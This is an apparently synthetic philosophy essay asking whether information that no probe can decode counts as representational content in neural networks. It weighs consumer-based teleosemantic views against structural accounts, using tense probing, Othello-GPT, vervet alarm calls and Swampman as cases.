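# Does information that no decoder can read count as representational content in neural networks?

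## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple units. The network's activations are the values those units take as it processes a particular input, and researchers usually examine them to find out what information the network has extracted from a sentence or a picture. If the activations at some layer vary with the tense of a sentence, or with the position of a disc on a game board, researchers tend to say that the layer represents the tense or the position. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for such a claim to be true. Their disagreement matters in practice mainly when nobody can recover the tense or position from the activations.

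A language model processes the sentence "She drove her car". A researcher records the few thousand numbers at one of the model's middle layers, does the same for many other sentences, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to sort the sentences into past and present tense from those numbers alone. If the probe does no better than chance on new sentences, does the layer represent a sentence's tense?

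*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports training linear probes, which compute weighted sums of activations, to read tense from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The probes scored perfectly at the best layer of each model. To test whether the models use this information, the researchers added a direction for a chosen tense to one layer's activations at each step of writing. When the prompt asked for any sentence at all, the output was intact and in the chosen tense 94 percent of the time for Llama and 96 percent for Qwen. With prompts that favoured a particular sentence, the best rate was 73 percent. The researchers scored the outputs by running them back through the model and applying their own probes, so the check is not quite independent. In these models, then, tense can be read from the activations and affects what the models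 write. The puzzle arises in altered versions of this case, where the tense cannot be read, does not affect the output, or both.

### Vehicles, contents, producers and consumers

Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that represents something, here a list of activations. The content is what that state represents, here that the event is in the past. Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that machine-learning papers often use "feature" for either one.

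The producer is the set of layers up to this point, which generate the state in response to the sentence. The consumer is whatever takes the state as input and computes or acts on it, in this case the later layers. A decoder is any procedure that recovers a fact from a state. This includes the researcher's probe, which sits outside the network, and whatever the later layers do to recover the tense, if they do recover it.

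A consumer can take in a state without recovering a given fact from it. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone who navigates with it uses the information it carries about the streets, while someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses only the paper. Later layers might likewise depend heavily on a state, and change their output whenever it changes, in ways unrelated to tense.

A state misrepresents when its content is false of the situation it is about. For example, the layer might go into the state that means "past" while the network is processing "She drives her car". Most philosophers want a theory of content to allow for misrepresentation, but this is hard to do with information alone.

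### Information, content and belief

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) gives the average uncertainty about X in bits. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

Let X be the tense of a sentence, past or present with equal probability, so that H(X) is 1 bit. Let Y be the sign of a single unit's activation, and suppose it is positive for 90 percent of past sentences and 10 percent of present ones. A positive sign then means the sentence is 90 percent likely to be past, and a negative sign means it is 90 percent likely to be present. The remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the unit carries about 0.53 bits about the tense. It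 would carry the full bit if the sign were positive for every past sentence and no present one, and nothing if the sign were positive for half of each, because H(X|Y) would then equal H(X).

The definition puts no limit on computing power. It compares probabilities, and the labour of working them out does not enter. (An alternative measure from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, counts only what a specified, limited class of decoders can extract.)

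In machine learning, "representation" often means no more than this kind of dependence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the loosest usage of the term, on which any internal state that depends statistically on x represents x. On this usage, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This is convenient for many purposes, but it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Suppose a brain region responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. It carries information about the category "face or face-like outlet", so on the purely statistical account its response to an outlet is not a mistake. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as something any theory of representation has to deal with.

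Information and representation also differ in other ways. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge in the image also correlates with a boundary between two objects and with a bit of surface texture, and Baker and colleagues point out that on the loose usage it represents all of these at once. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Yetman observes. Smoke carries exactly as much information about fire as fire does about smoke. Representation is not symmetric in this way, since nobody supposes that the tense of a sentence represents the activations of a network that reads it. So on most philosophical accounts, a state needs something beyond information to have content, though the accounts differ over what that is.

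Having content requires much less than being a belief. Cognitive scientists ascribe content to feature detectors in the visual system and to the parse trees that people supposedly build while they listen, and few would call either a belief. Yetman argues that large language models have representations but stays neutral on whether these amount to beliefs, concepts or knowledge. The question here is whether unreadable states have content in this modest sense, so a "yes" would not show that a network believes anything.

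### What "no decoder can read it" can mean

We can infer little about why a probe failed from the failure alone. Baker and colleagues point out that when researchers cannot decode a fact from a brain scan, the brain may still carry it in a form too local or too brief for the scanner to detect. For networks, it helps to separate three situations.

A fact is *unread so far* if no decoder yet built recovers it, though a feasible one may exist. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, probed several sentence encoders, including an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a sentence into a vector and then rebuild the sentence from it. When a probe had to pick which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, it succeeded only 17.5 percent of the time on one version of the autoencoder, against 88.8 percent on the same architecture with random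 weights. Conneau and colleagues suggest that training led the autoencoder to store the words in a form "not easily readable by our MLP", the small neural network that served as their probe. This is a conjecture, but a natural one unless the autoencoder rebuilt sentences poorly, because rebuilding a sentence requires information about its words.

A better-documented case is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello without seeing a board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that linear probes were poor at identifying which squares were black, white or empty, and that nonlinear probes did much better on the same activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give about 75 percent accuracy for the linear probe and up to 98.7 percent for the nonlinear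 one. When they relabeled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99.6 percent.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares probe scores with a floor, which is the score a decoder can reach from simple facts about the input without using the network. A decoder that uses who placed each disc but ignores later flips gets 80 percent of the squares right. The linear black-and-white probe got only 75 percent. That result alone gave no evidence that the network tracks flips, but changing the labels reversed the conclusion.

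A fact may instead be *infeasible to read*, meaning that the state determines it but no decoder with realistic computing power could recover it. *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives a mathematical example. Let f be a rule that turns every string of n bits into a different string of n bits, and suppose f is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. (Cryptographers call this a one-way permutation, and encryption depends on similar gaps in difficulty.) Pick a string X at random and let the state be f(X). Since each X has its own f(X), the mutual information between them is the full n bits, the same as if the state were X itself. Now consider whether the number of ones at some randomly chosen positions in X is odd or even. Anyone who has X can find out by counting, but a theorem of Goldreich and Levin implies that no efficient procedure given f(X) instead of X does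 noticeably better than guessing.

The result assumes that one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved, and it covers only these odd-or-even questions as n grows large. A one-way rule could still leave half the bits of X readable. So it makes little sense to call a state infeasible to read without saying which fact someone is trying to read from it.

Finally, a state may be *uninformative*, meaning that, taken alone, it is statistically independent of the fact, so no decoder, however powerful, could recover the fact from it. For example, we could code a sentence's tense as 1 for past and 0 for present, toss a fair coin, reverse the digit if the coin lands heads, and keep only the result. The tense helps to produce the final digit, but that digit is 1 half the time whichever tense the sentence has, so the mutual information between tense and digit is zero.

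Anyone who also knows how the coin landed can recover the tense immediately. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) gives the general version, in which two independent strings of n bits share essentially no information, but share n bits given a third string that marks where they differ. The state is therefore uninformative only when taken alone. The tense is easy to read if the vehicle is the digit together with the coin, so a theory of content has to specify whether the vehicle is the digit alone or the digit with the coin.

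### Reading a state and using it

An outsider may be able to read a fact from a system's state even if the system itself doesn't use that fact. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. An observer with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think the pond represents it. In neural networks, Conneau and colleagues could tell past from present tense in 89.2 percent of sentences using the vectors of an encoder with random weights, slightly more often than with the trained autoencoder of the same design. No part of the random encoder had been trained to use tense.

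A sceptic might likewise say that researchers can decode the Othello board from the network's activations but that the network does not represent it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this position. Researchers usually test it by intervening on the activations. Nanda and colleagues changed the activations so that a square changed owner, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the intervention. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board state, and there is no comparable evidence that the random encoder uses tense.

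| | The system uses the fact | The system does not use the fact |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can read it | Tense in Llama-3.1-8B; the "mine" and "yours" squares in Othello-GPT | Tense in an encoder with random weights; the word in the ripples |
| An outsider cannot read it | Probably the words in the autoencoder's vector, which the probe mostly missed and the network needs for rebuilding the sentence | The opening case, if the later layers make no use of tense either |

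If a later layer extracts the tense, a copy of that layer is itself a decoder, and an outsider with full access to the network could use it. So if using a fact means extracting it, a literal reading of "no decoder can read it" rules out the lower left-hand cell and leaves only the lower right-hand one.

The dispute is also hardest here, because probes find nothing and interventions on the state change nothing that bears on the fact. The only evidence left is knowledge of how the state came about. Someone who built the scrambling rule knows that f(X) fixes X, though no practical decoder would reveal it. Two people could agree about the wiring, the probabilities and how much computation every possible decoder needs, and still disagree about whether the state represents anything. What they disagree about also depends on which kind of state in that cell they are considering. An unused state that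 no decoder has read yet may turn out to be readable next year. A state that is infeasible to read will not, though it still differs with every difference in the fact. An uninformative state does not reliably vary with the fact, and only its history connects the two.

### The main answers

On one family of views, a state has content only if something uses it. The best-known version is teleosemantics, which, according to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), requires both the right history of selection in the producer and the right use downstream. Other philosophers place content in structure, so that a state represents whatever its internal relations mirror, even if nothing exploits the match. Others hold that a state represents what produced it, or what its producer has the function of responding to, whatever happens to the state afterwards. One could also treat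 representation as relative, so that a state represents a fact only for a reader with the means to recover it. Baker and colleagues endorse no single conception because they think different research projects need different ones.

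## The view that content requires something that uses it

The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" means what it does because English speakers understand it that way. But Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that if understanding the sentence consists in having a thought about Elvis, we still need to know what gives that thought its content. Explaining it by a further thought leads to a regress, so a state's content can't always come from somebody interpreting it.

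Papineau avoids the regress by counting an action as an interpretation. A monkey that looks up when it hears a certain call treats the call as a sign of danger overhead, even if it has no thoughts about danger. Papineau and Ruth Millikan ("Biosemantics", 1989) are among the most influential defenders of a theory built on this idea. On their theory, a state has content only if it has a consumer, and what the consumer does with the state determines its content.

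### How a response fixes the meaning of a call

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the leopard call they run up into trees, when they hear the eagle call they look up, and when they hear the snake call they look down. The monkey that calls is the producer and the monkeys that hear it are the consumers. In Papineau's account, a call means whatever would make the hearers' response appropriate, regardless of what prompted the caller.

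In general, if a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. When R is the eagle call, B is looking up, E is survival, and C is the presence of an eagle. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A vervet's visual system presumably goes into some state when the vervet sees an eagle, and its motor system responds to that state, so by the same reasoning the state has the content "eagle".

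Papineau considers what would follow if most eagle calls were false alarms, without claiming that they are. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an eagle appears in ten of 10,000 short periods. The monkeys call in all ten, and also in 190 others when a cloud or an aeroplane goes by, so only one call in twenty coincides with an eagle. Natural selection could easily favour such jumpy monkeys. If death is a thousand times as bad for a monkey as a wasted glance, looking up is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above about one in a thousand.

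The habit of calling and looking up persists because it helps the monkeys in the ten periods with an eagle. Looking up at a cloud doesn't help them. So the call means "eagle", and the other 190 calls are false. If we went by correlation alone, we might translate the call as "eagle, cloud or aeroplane", and then no call would ever be a mistake. Teleosemantics therefore has an answer to the disjunction problem, which purely statistical accounts lack.

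With the same numbers, a consumer can make good use of information that a decoder seems unable to read. Even after a call, the best guess is "no eagle," so a decoder that must guess "eagle" or "no eagle" will be right 99.9 percent of the time whether or not it uses the calls. Measured in bits, however, the calls remove about half of the uncertainty about eagles. A researcher who scored a probe only by its accuracy would miss information that the monkeys rely on to survive.

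### How specific the content is

Jerry Fodor argued that biological purposes leave content indeterminate. A frog snaps its tongue at any small, black, moving thing, so it is unclear why the state that triggers the snap should represent a fly. Papineau replies that catching a speck of dirt doesn't help the frog. But catching a fly helps only if the fly reaches the stomach and the frog can digest it. By this reasoning, the state might equally represent food for the stomach, a source of nutrients or an aid to reproduction.

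Papineau's solution is to look for the function that belongs to one component in particular. A heart has done its job if it pumps, even when the lungs fail to put oxygen in the blood. Likewise, the system that turns the frog's head and fires its tongue has done its job once it has caught a fly, since swallowing is the job of something else. The state that guides this system therefore represents a fly in a certain direction. (Karen Neander, from whom Papineau takes the notion of a specific function, concluded that it represents a small black thing.)

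A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski raises another problem for the theory. Imaginary creatures called kimu have one predator, the snorf, which hunts at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu notice red things and approach them, so they climb hills to see the sunrise. Snorf are bad at climbing, so the trait spreads. On Papineau's account, the new state represents something like "no snorf here", because approaching red things helps the kimu only when it takes them away from snorf. Yet it seems natural to say that the state represents red.

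Papineau accepts this for the kimu as Pietroski first describes them. He thinks the opposite intuition comes from imagining that they have ordinary colour vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If one state served all those purposes, the condition common to its successful uses might well be that something is red.

On this view, what a network's tense state represents depends on how later layers use it. If they use it only to choose verb endings, it may represent only the grammatical form of the sentence. If they also use it to answer questions about what has already happened, "the event is in the past" is a better candidate for its content. A probe that reads tense perfectly from the state cannot distinguish these possibilities, because past-tense grammar and past events nearly always occur together in ordinary text.

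A representation may have imperative content as well as descriptive content. A hen's food call informs her chicks that there is food nearby and directs them to come and eat it. Millikan calls states of this sort *pushmi-pullyu* representations. Artiga explains in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the condition for the consumer's success gives such a state its descriptive content, and the effect the state is supposed to produce gives it its imperative content. Klerings and colleagues made a language model write in the past tense by adding a direction to its activations. Their result fits a state that means "this is past" and a state that means "write in the past tense" equally well. Artiga doubts that Millikan can keep the two kinds of content apart, and argues that adding imperative content to her account gives every representation both kinds.

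### Consumers that have stopped working

In Millikan's version of the theory, content depends on the consumer's past rather than on how it responds now. Artiga states this version using what Millikan calls a Normal explanation, which describes how a trait performed its function on the past occasions when it did so. A state R represents S if R passes between a producer and a consumer that have the right functions, and if the simplest Normal explanation of the consumer's success must mention S. For example, beavers slap the water with their tails, and other beavers flee. The slap represents danger because we have to mention approaching danger to explain why fleeing was worthwhile.

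A part keeps a function of this historical kind even when it can no longer perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, which is why we say it is malfunctioning. Similarly, if an injury stopped a vervet's motor system from responding to its visual system, an eagle would still put the visual system into its usual state, but the monkey would stand still. On the historical version, the state would still represent an eagle, because the explanation of why vervets have such states would not have changed.

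Engineers could produce the same situation in a network. Suppose they train a translation model with an extra output that has to report the tense of each sentence. Correcting this output's errors makes a middle layer code tense clearly. Before releasing the model, they delete the extra output. No other part ever used that coding, so nothing in the released model recovers the tense from the layer. But the layer codes tense because doing so once helped the extra output do its job, so on the historical version it still represents tense. This kind of content requires that a consumer once existed, but not that anything can recover the fact today.

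The content need not last forever. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but penguins' flippers no longer have that function. To handle such cases, some philosophers tie functions to recent selection. On their view, the layer would lose its content if engineers kept training the model for a long time without the extra output. Ordinary use after release would not have this effect, because it involves no further training.

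On Millikan's account, a state can have content even if it has never occurred before and so has no history of its own. A honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction and distance of nectar, and a dance may indicate a place that no earlier dance has. It still has content, because selection favoured the general system that matches dances to places. Similarly, a neural network almost never enters exactly the same state twice, but the state produced by a new sentence can get its content from a general way of coding sentences that the network learned in training.

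### Swampman and the present-day version

If content depends on history, then something without a history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being, called Swampman. Swampman would walk, talk and avoid obstacles as we do. But on the historical version of the view, he would have no beliefs or perceptions about anything, because natural selection never shaped him and he has never learned anything.

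Many defenders of the theory accept this conclusion. They compare it to the discovery that whales are not fish, where people were right to give up ordinary opinion for a good theory. Papineau instead says that the theory concerns what representation is in the actual world. We can imagine a liquid that behaves like water and isn't H2O, but that is no objection to chemistry. He concedes that if a swampman really existed, the theory would be false. But he thinks that every real system that represents anything has a history of selection, and that we need to know that history to work out what the system's parts are for.

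This defence may be less secure for networks. A copy of a trained network is no counterexample, since it descends from the original much as offspring descend from parents. But engineers can leave a network's early layers at their random starting weights and train only the later ones. Conneau and colleagues found that tense could be read from an encoder with random weights, so the later layers might well learn to use it. The later layers would then be a consumer with the right sort of history, but no process would have shaped the early layers to supply them with information about tense. As Artiga states the theory, the producer must also have the function of helping the consumer. Papineau could reply that the engineers chose the random layers for a purpose, and he allows that designers can give artificial codes their content. That reply seems reasonable if the engineers had tense in mind,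 but less convincing if they had never thought about it.

Some philosophers would drop the demand on the producer and put a stricter one on the consumer, which must be capable of independent action. On this view, even a very simple sensor can produce representations if something uses its signals in the right way. They favor this change partly because Millikan's conditions seem to admit too much, since a gland's hormone and the organ that responds to it might meet them. A single layer of a network probably does not act independently, so the whole model, when it selects its output, is a better candidate for the consumer.

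Other accounts do not appeal to history. According to success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, the truth condition of a belief is the set of circumstances in which acting on it would satisfy one's desires. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed similar accounts of signals. On these accounts, Swampman has beliefs as soon as he can act on them. The drawback is that content depends on a working part that uses it, so the tense layer in the released translation model would have lost its content when the engineers deleted the extra output.

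If the historical version is right, experiments on a network cannot by themselves show whether it has representations. Two networks with identical weights, one trained and one produced by a freak accident, would give the same results under every probe and intervention, but only the trained one would have representations. A researcher would also need to know where the weights came from.

### Content that learning has not yet reached

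Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, locates content in the likely future. He begins with a difficulty for Fred Dretske, who held that a state N represents whatever fact F it indicated when learning gave it control over some behaviour. If indicating F requires that N never occur without F (P(F|N) = 1), almost no state qualifies, because learners make mistakes throughout their training. If a weaker correlation is enough, N indicates too many things. A state that controls a bird's pecking may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks. Dretske recognised the danger, and Buckner quotes his remark that without a determinate function one can always excuse a system of error by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

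Buckner proposes that a state represents the property that error-correcting learning would most likely make it indicate better, if learning changes it at all. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". Her state for cats also responded to tigers. Because children reliably learn to tell the two apart, Buckner says the state meant "cat" all along and she was wrong about the tiger.

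Buckner argues that this is not circular and does not require the future to cause the present error, because the system finds its mistakes by checking its predictions against what it perceives now. A child who mistakes a decoy for a duck expects it to quack and have feathers. When it doesn't, she can adjust what she counts as a duck, without knowing where such adjustments will eventually lead. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets, no matter how many it catches, never makes such adjustments, so it has no content of this kind, though Buckner allows that it may have simpler kinds.

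It is unclear how Buckner's theory applies to a language model whose weights no longer change after release. On a strict reading, the model resembles the frog because it has stopped correcting its states. The theory also concerns states that learning already revises in response to error, so it does not automatically cover states that the system ignores.

We could loosen the requirement and say that a state represents a fact if the system could acquire a consumer for that fact. But retraining can attach a consumer to almost any information that is feasible to read. The random encoder would then represent tense even though nothing had been trained to use that information. This comes close to treating all usable information as content, and it would erase the distinction between carrying information and representing something, which consumer theories are meant to explain. States that are infeasible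 to read would still have no content, because no amount of training would produce a consumer that could use them.

### Tests for networks

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the consumer view into a set of tests. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as tense:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
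2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of some input.

To test for information, Harding trains a probe. She scores it by its cross-entropy loss, which is high when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. If Z is the property and h the activations, the expected loss can never be smaller than H(Z|h). It follows that

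I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

If Z is tense and H(Z) is again 1 bit, a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about tense. A probe with a loss of 1 bit shows only that they carry at least zero bits, which is always true, so a failed probe doesn't establish that the information is absent. Harding nonetheless says that activations carry information about a property if and only if we can find a successful probe. By that criterion, whether a state that no probe has yet read carries information depends on whether "can" covers any possible probe or only those we could find with current methods.

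She tests for use by intervening on the model. For example, a language model completing "The man with the children ... at us" should choose "waves" over "wave", because only one man is waving. To find out whether the model relies on information about singular and plural, a researcher alters its activations so that suitable probes become less certain about number. If the model's answers get worse, it was using that information. The alteration must also leave other properties alone. If it damaged the model's information about which words belong together, that damage could explain the worse answers instead.

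Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the way the later layers read the activations, so the probes should be about as simple as those layers, and linear if the layers are linear. She leaves open exactly which probes qualify. To test for misrepresentation, a researcher shifts the activations towards the truth about the property and checks whether the output improves.

All of this requires at least one successful probe. Without one, a researcher cannot tell whether an alteration has removed information about tense or about something else. A state could therefore meet Harding's criteria for information and use even though her tests could not show it.

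Yetman's four conditions for representation overlap with Harding's. A state R of a system represents a feature if R carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

Yetman departs from Harding on two points. Her criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas he thinks a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any part of the city to any other. He also drops misrepresentation from his criteria. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will fail consistently, and a driver whose map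 is right only about the highways will do well as long as they stay on them.

Yetman claims only that his conditions are jointly sufficient for representation. He stays neutral on whether they are necessary, and he doubts that anyone can give a full analysis of the concept. So an unused state that fails his conditions may still represent something. To conclude that it doesn't, we need a claim like Millikan's, as Artiga states it, that a state is a representation if *and only if* it stands between a suitable producer and consumer.

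### Why training gives unused states no function

For most networks, the relevant history is training. After each batch of examples, gradient descent computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error at the output, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists learning among the processes that may give states their functions, though it adds that philosophers do not agree on which processes qualify. Unlike natural selection, gradient descent does not choose among competing individuals, but it does leave a network with certain weights because of what those weights do, which is the main idea behind historical functions.

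Consider one direction in a layer's activations. Let a be the strength of the activations along that direction, L the loss, and w any earlier weight that affects a. By the chain rule, the part of the gradient for w that passes through a is

(∂L/∂a) × (∂a/∂w).

If changing a never changes the output, it never changes the loss, so ∂L/∂a is zero. The product ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂w is then also zero, and what a carries never causes gradient descent to adjust w. The direction may still change during training, because w also affects other parts of the layer. It may even vary systematically with tense, but the usefulness of that variation will not be the reason. On the historical version, training therefore gives the direction no function, and so no content.

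The word "never" is important. Suppose a later unit computes z = u × a plus some other terms, and that u is zero at the moment, so the unit ignores a. The direction itself receives no training signal, since ∂L/∂a = u × ∂L/∂z = 0. The weight that would read it is in a different position, because

∂L/∂u = a × ∂L/∂z,

which can differ from zero. If a carries something that would reduce the error, training will tend to move u away from zero. The unit then starts to use a, and a starts to receive a training signal of its own. So when a later layer could read a direction and still ignores it through a long training run, the likeliest reason is that reading it would not have helped.

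Producer and consumer therefore develop together. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* argues that teleosemantics cannot explain how representation begins, because it relies on concepts that apply only to a system already organised to represent things. Training doesn't seem to involve this circularity. At the start, the weights are random and no layer has the function of supplying another with anything. The two lines of algebra above describe how a dependence on tense and a use for it can reinforce each other, without using the concept of content. There may be no exact step at which the first representation appears, but the same is true of many things that develop gradually.

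### States that later layers use, and states that nothing uses

Suppose the later layers of a trained network use a state's information about tense, but no outsider has managed to read it yet. The state still represents tense on both the historical and the present-day version of the view, and the failure of outside probes affects only our evidence. The words in Conneau and colleagues' autoencoder are probably in this situation. Such information can be decoded, because the later layers already act as a decoder. That decoder does not have to be accurate, as the jumpy vervets show.

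A state may have a consumer for one fact even if reading another fact from it is infeasible. Many login systems scramble a password with a one-way rule and store only the result. When someone types a string, the system scrambles it and compares the results. The system acts on whether the string is the right one, so on a consumer theory the scrambled string can represent that. No part of the system has ever acted on whether the password contains an odd number of vowels, and none could work it out from the scrambled version. The scrambled version may still completely determine the answer, but on the consumer view it doesn't represent that fact, however high the mutual information between the two.

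Millikan's theory and the present-day theories agree that a state nothing has ever used has no content. Harding's use criterion also excludes it, while Yetman's conditions leave the matter open. On the historical version, a state would have content if it once had a consumer that has since broken or disappeared, as with the tense layer in the translation model. Two states that are now unused could then be equally unreadable, but only the one that once had a consumer would represent something.

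Papineau's best reason for holding that an unused state represents nothing is that we mention content to explain success. If we only want to know why someone's arm moved, we can describe the causes inside their head and leave out the outside world. But suppose a fisherman puts his traps in a certain bay because he believes there are lobsters there. He catches some because the belief is true. If nothing acts on a state, no success or failure depends on whether it is true, so its content would explain nothing.

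That is a good reason to doubt that such content would be useful to psychologists, but a weaker reason to think that it doesn't exist. Someone might say that a state can match the world in the right way before anything uses the match, and that a consumer that appears later exploits content that was already there. Philosophers call this *unexploited content*, and the case for it rests on the structure of the state.

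## The view that content lies in structure, used or not

A street map of London still matches London while it lies in a drawer. Distances on the paper are proportional to distances in the city, and anyone who took the map out could find their way with it. If this match is what makes it a map of London, it needs no current user, and perhaps it never needed one. In the same way, activations whose structure matches something could represent it even if no later layer uses them.

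### What it takes for one structure to mirror another

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a precise definition. Take some vehicles, such as the dots on a map, and a relation V that holds between some of them. Take also some things in the world and a relation H between those. V corresponds to H if there is a function f, assigning one of the things to each vehicle, such that for every pair of vehicles

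V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In words, V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things assigned to them.

Suppose a map has dots for Swansea, Cardiff and London, V is the relation "is to the right of", and H is the relation "is east of". The dots appear in that order from left to right, and the cities lie in the same order from west to east, so the dots satisfy the definition. If a printer swapped the dots for Cardiff and Swansea, the Swansea dot would be to the right of the Cardiff dot although Swansea is not east of Cardiff, and the correspondence would fail for that assignment of dots to cities.

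V does not have to resemble H. Place cells are neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places may not be close together in the brain, but they tend to activate one another, so co-activation corresponds to nearness. When the rat is at rest, the cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken or is about to take. Shea supposes, simplifying a little, that the rat compares several such sequences and follows the shortest one that leads to food.

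A layer of a network could mirror something in the same way. Tense has little structure to mirror, since it has only two values in our example. But a layer might place sentences along a line according to how long ago the events happened, with "She drove home this morning" near one end and "She rode home in 1850" near the other. The order of the activations would then match the order of the events. If no later layer responds to that order, does the layer represent when things happened?

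### The argument from learning

Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006), in *Representation and unexploited content*, argue that a theory of content must allow for representations whose content the system containing them cannot currently exploit. A review of the collection in which the essay appeared, edited by Graham Macdonald and Papineau, describes their example of a topographical map. Someone who does not understand how the map shows relief can still use it to work out which places lie north or east of others, but not how high they are, although the map carries that information too. Cummins and colleagues think that our brains are full of representations like this.

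We can put their argument in steps:

1. A system can learn to exploit something that a representation carries, without the representation changing.
2. What the system learns to exploit is part of the representation's content.
3. So the representation had that content before the system could exploit it.
4. If content consisted in use, the representation would not have had it yet.
5. So content does not consist in use.

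They make the same point about evolution. Natural selection can favour a brain state for carrying useful content only if the state already carries that content, so selection cannot be the source of it.

Step 1 seems right. If a hiker learns to read contour lines, her map doesn't change, but her first attempt to use it to avoid a steep slope may well succeed. Something about the map that was there before she learned must help explain that success.

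A defender of a consumer theory can still say that the map's contour lines meant heights all along, because a cartographer drew them for people to read and many people do read them. The layer that orders sentences by date is a better test, because no consumer had used that order before the training described here. Suppose engineers freeze every weight up to that layer and train a new output to identify which of two events happened first. Any given sentence produces the same activations at that layer before and after the training. The output might learn from only a few examples and then do well on new pairs of sentences, because the order was already in the activations.

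A defender of teleosemantics can resist step 2. Selection may favour a state because it corresponds to the world in a useful way, and that correspondence can exist before the state has the function of corresponding. A stone may be the right shape for cracking nuts before anyone cracks nuts with it. Its shape explains why people picked it up, but the stone wasn't a nutcracker until they used it as one.

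Shea's distinctions add detail to this reply. He calls a correspondence *exploitable* if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and if H and the things it relates matter to the system's functions. An exploitable correspondence fixes content only when it helps to explain how the system performs those functions. Many other correspondences are only *potentially exploitable*, meaning that the system could readily become sensitive to V or create a relation to which it is already sensitive. For example, a child may know "one", "two" and "three" merely as sounds. Once she has memorised the sequence, each word tends to bring the next to mind, which gives her a relation she can use for counting. On this account, the layer that orders sentences by date has a potentially exploitable correspondence before the engineers add the new output, and represents the order of events only afterwards.

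Cummins and colleagues reply that what they call content, and their opponents would call correspondence or information, is what "ultimately does the work in representationalist cognitive science". They have a point about learning, since the correspondence explains why the new output learns quickly and why it works on new sentences. Saying that the layer acquired content at the end of training doesn't improve either explanation, but calling the correspondence "content" from the start doesn't improve them either.

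Error is harder for defenders of this view to explain. Suppose the layer places an event of 1850 after one of 1870. Once the engineers have trained the output, it gets this pair wrong, and we can explain its answer by saying that the layer misrepresents the order. Before the training, it is hard to say what mistake the layer was making. Its order doesn't match the order of the events, but it exactly matches some other order, and nothing about the layer settles which of the two it should match. The reviewer raises a similar worry, asking how correspondence can determine what a state represents when the state misrepresents.

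A defender of unexploited content might reply that an error is a mismatch between what a state represents and what the system applies it to. This account is coherent, but it relies on use. On this account, a state that was never applied to anything would have content but could never be wrong. Learning therefore gives us good reason to think that structure can exist before it is used, but rather less reason to call that structure content.

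Cummins has another complaint about what he calls use theories, which *The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) takes up: they make scientific explanations vacuous. If a state's meaning "food on the left" simply consisted in its sending the rat left to the food, we could hardly explain the rat's success by citing what the state means. A structural theory avoids this problem, because a map's match with the ground is one thing and the walker's arrival is another. (The 2008 article finds a fatal objection to Cummins's own theory, but develops another that does not appeal to use.)

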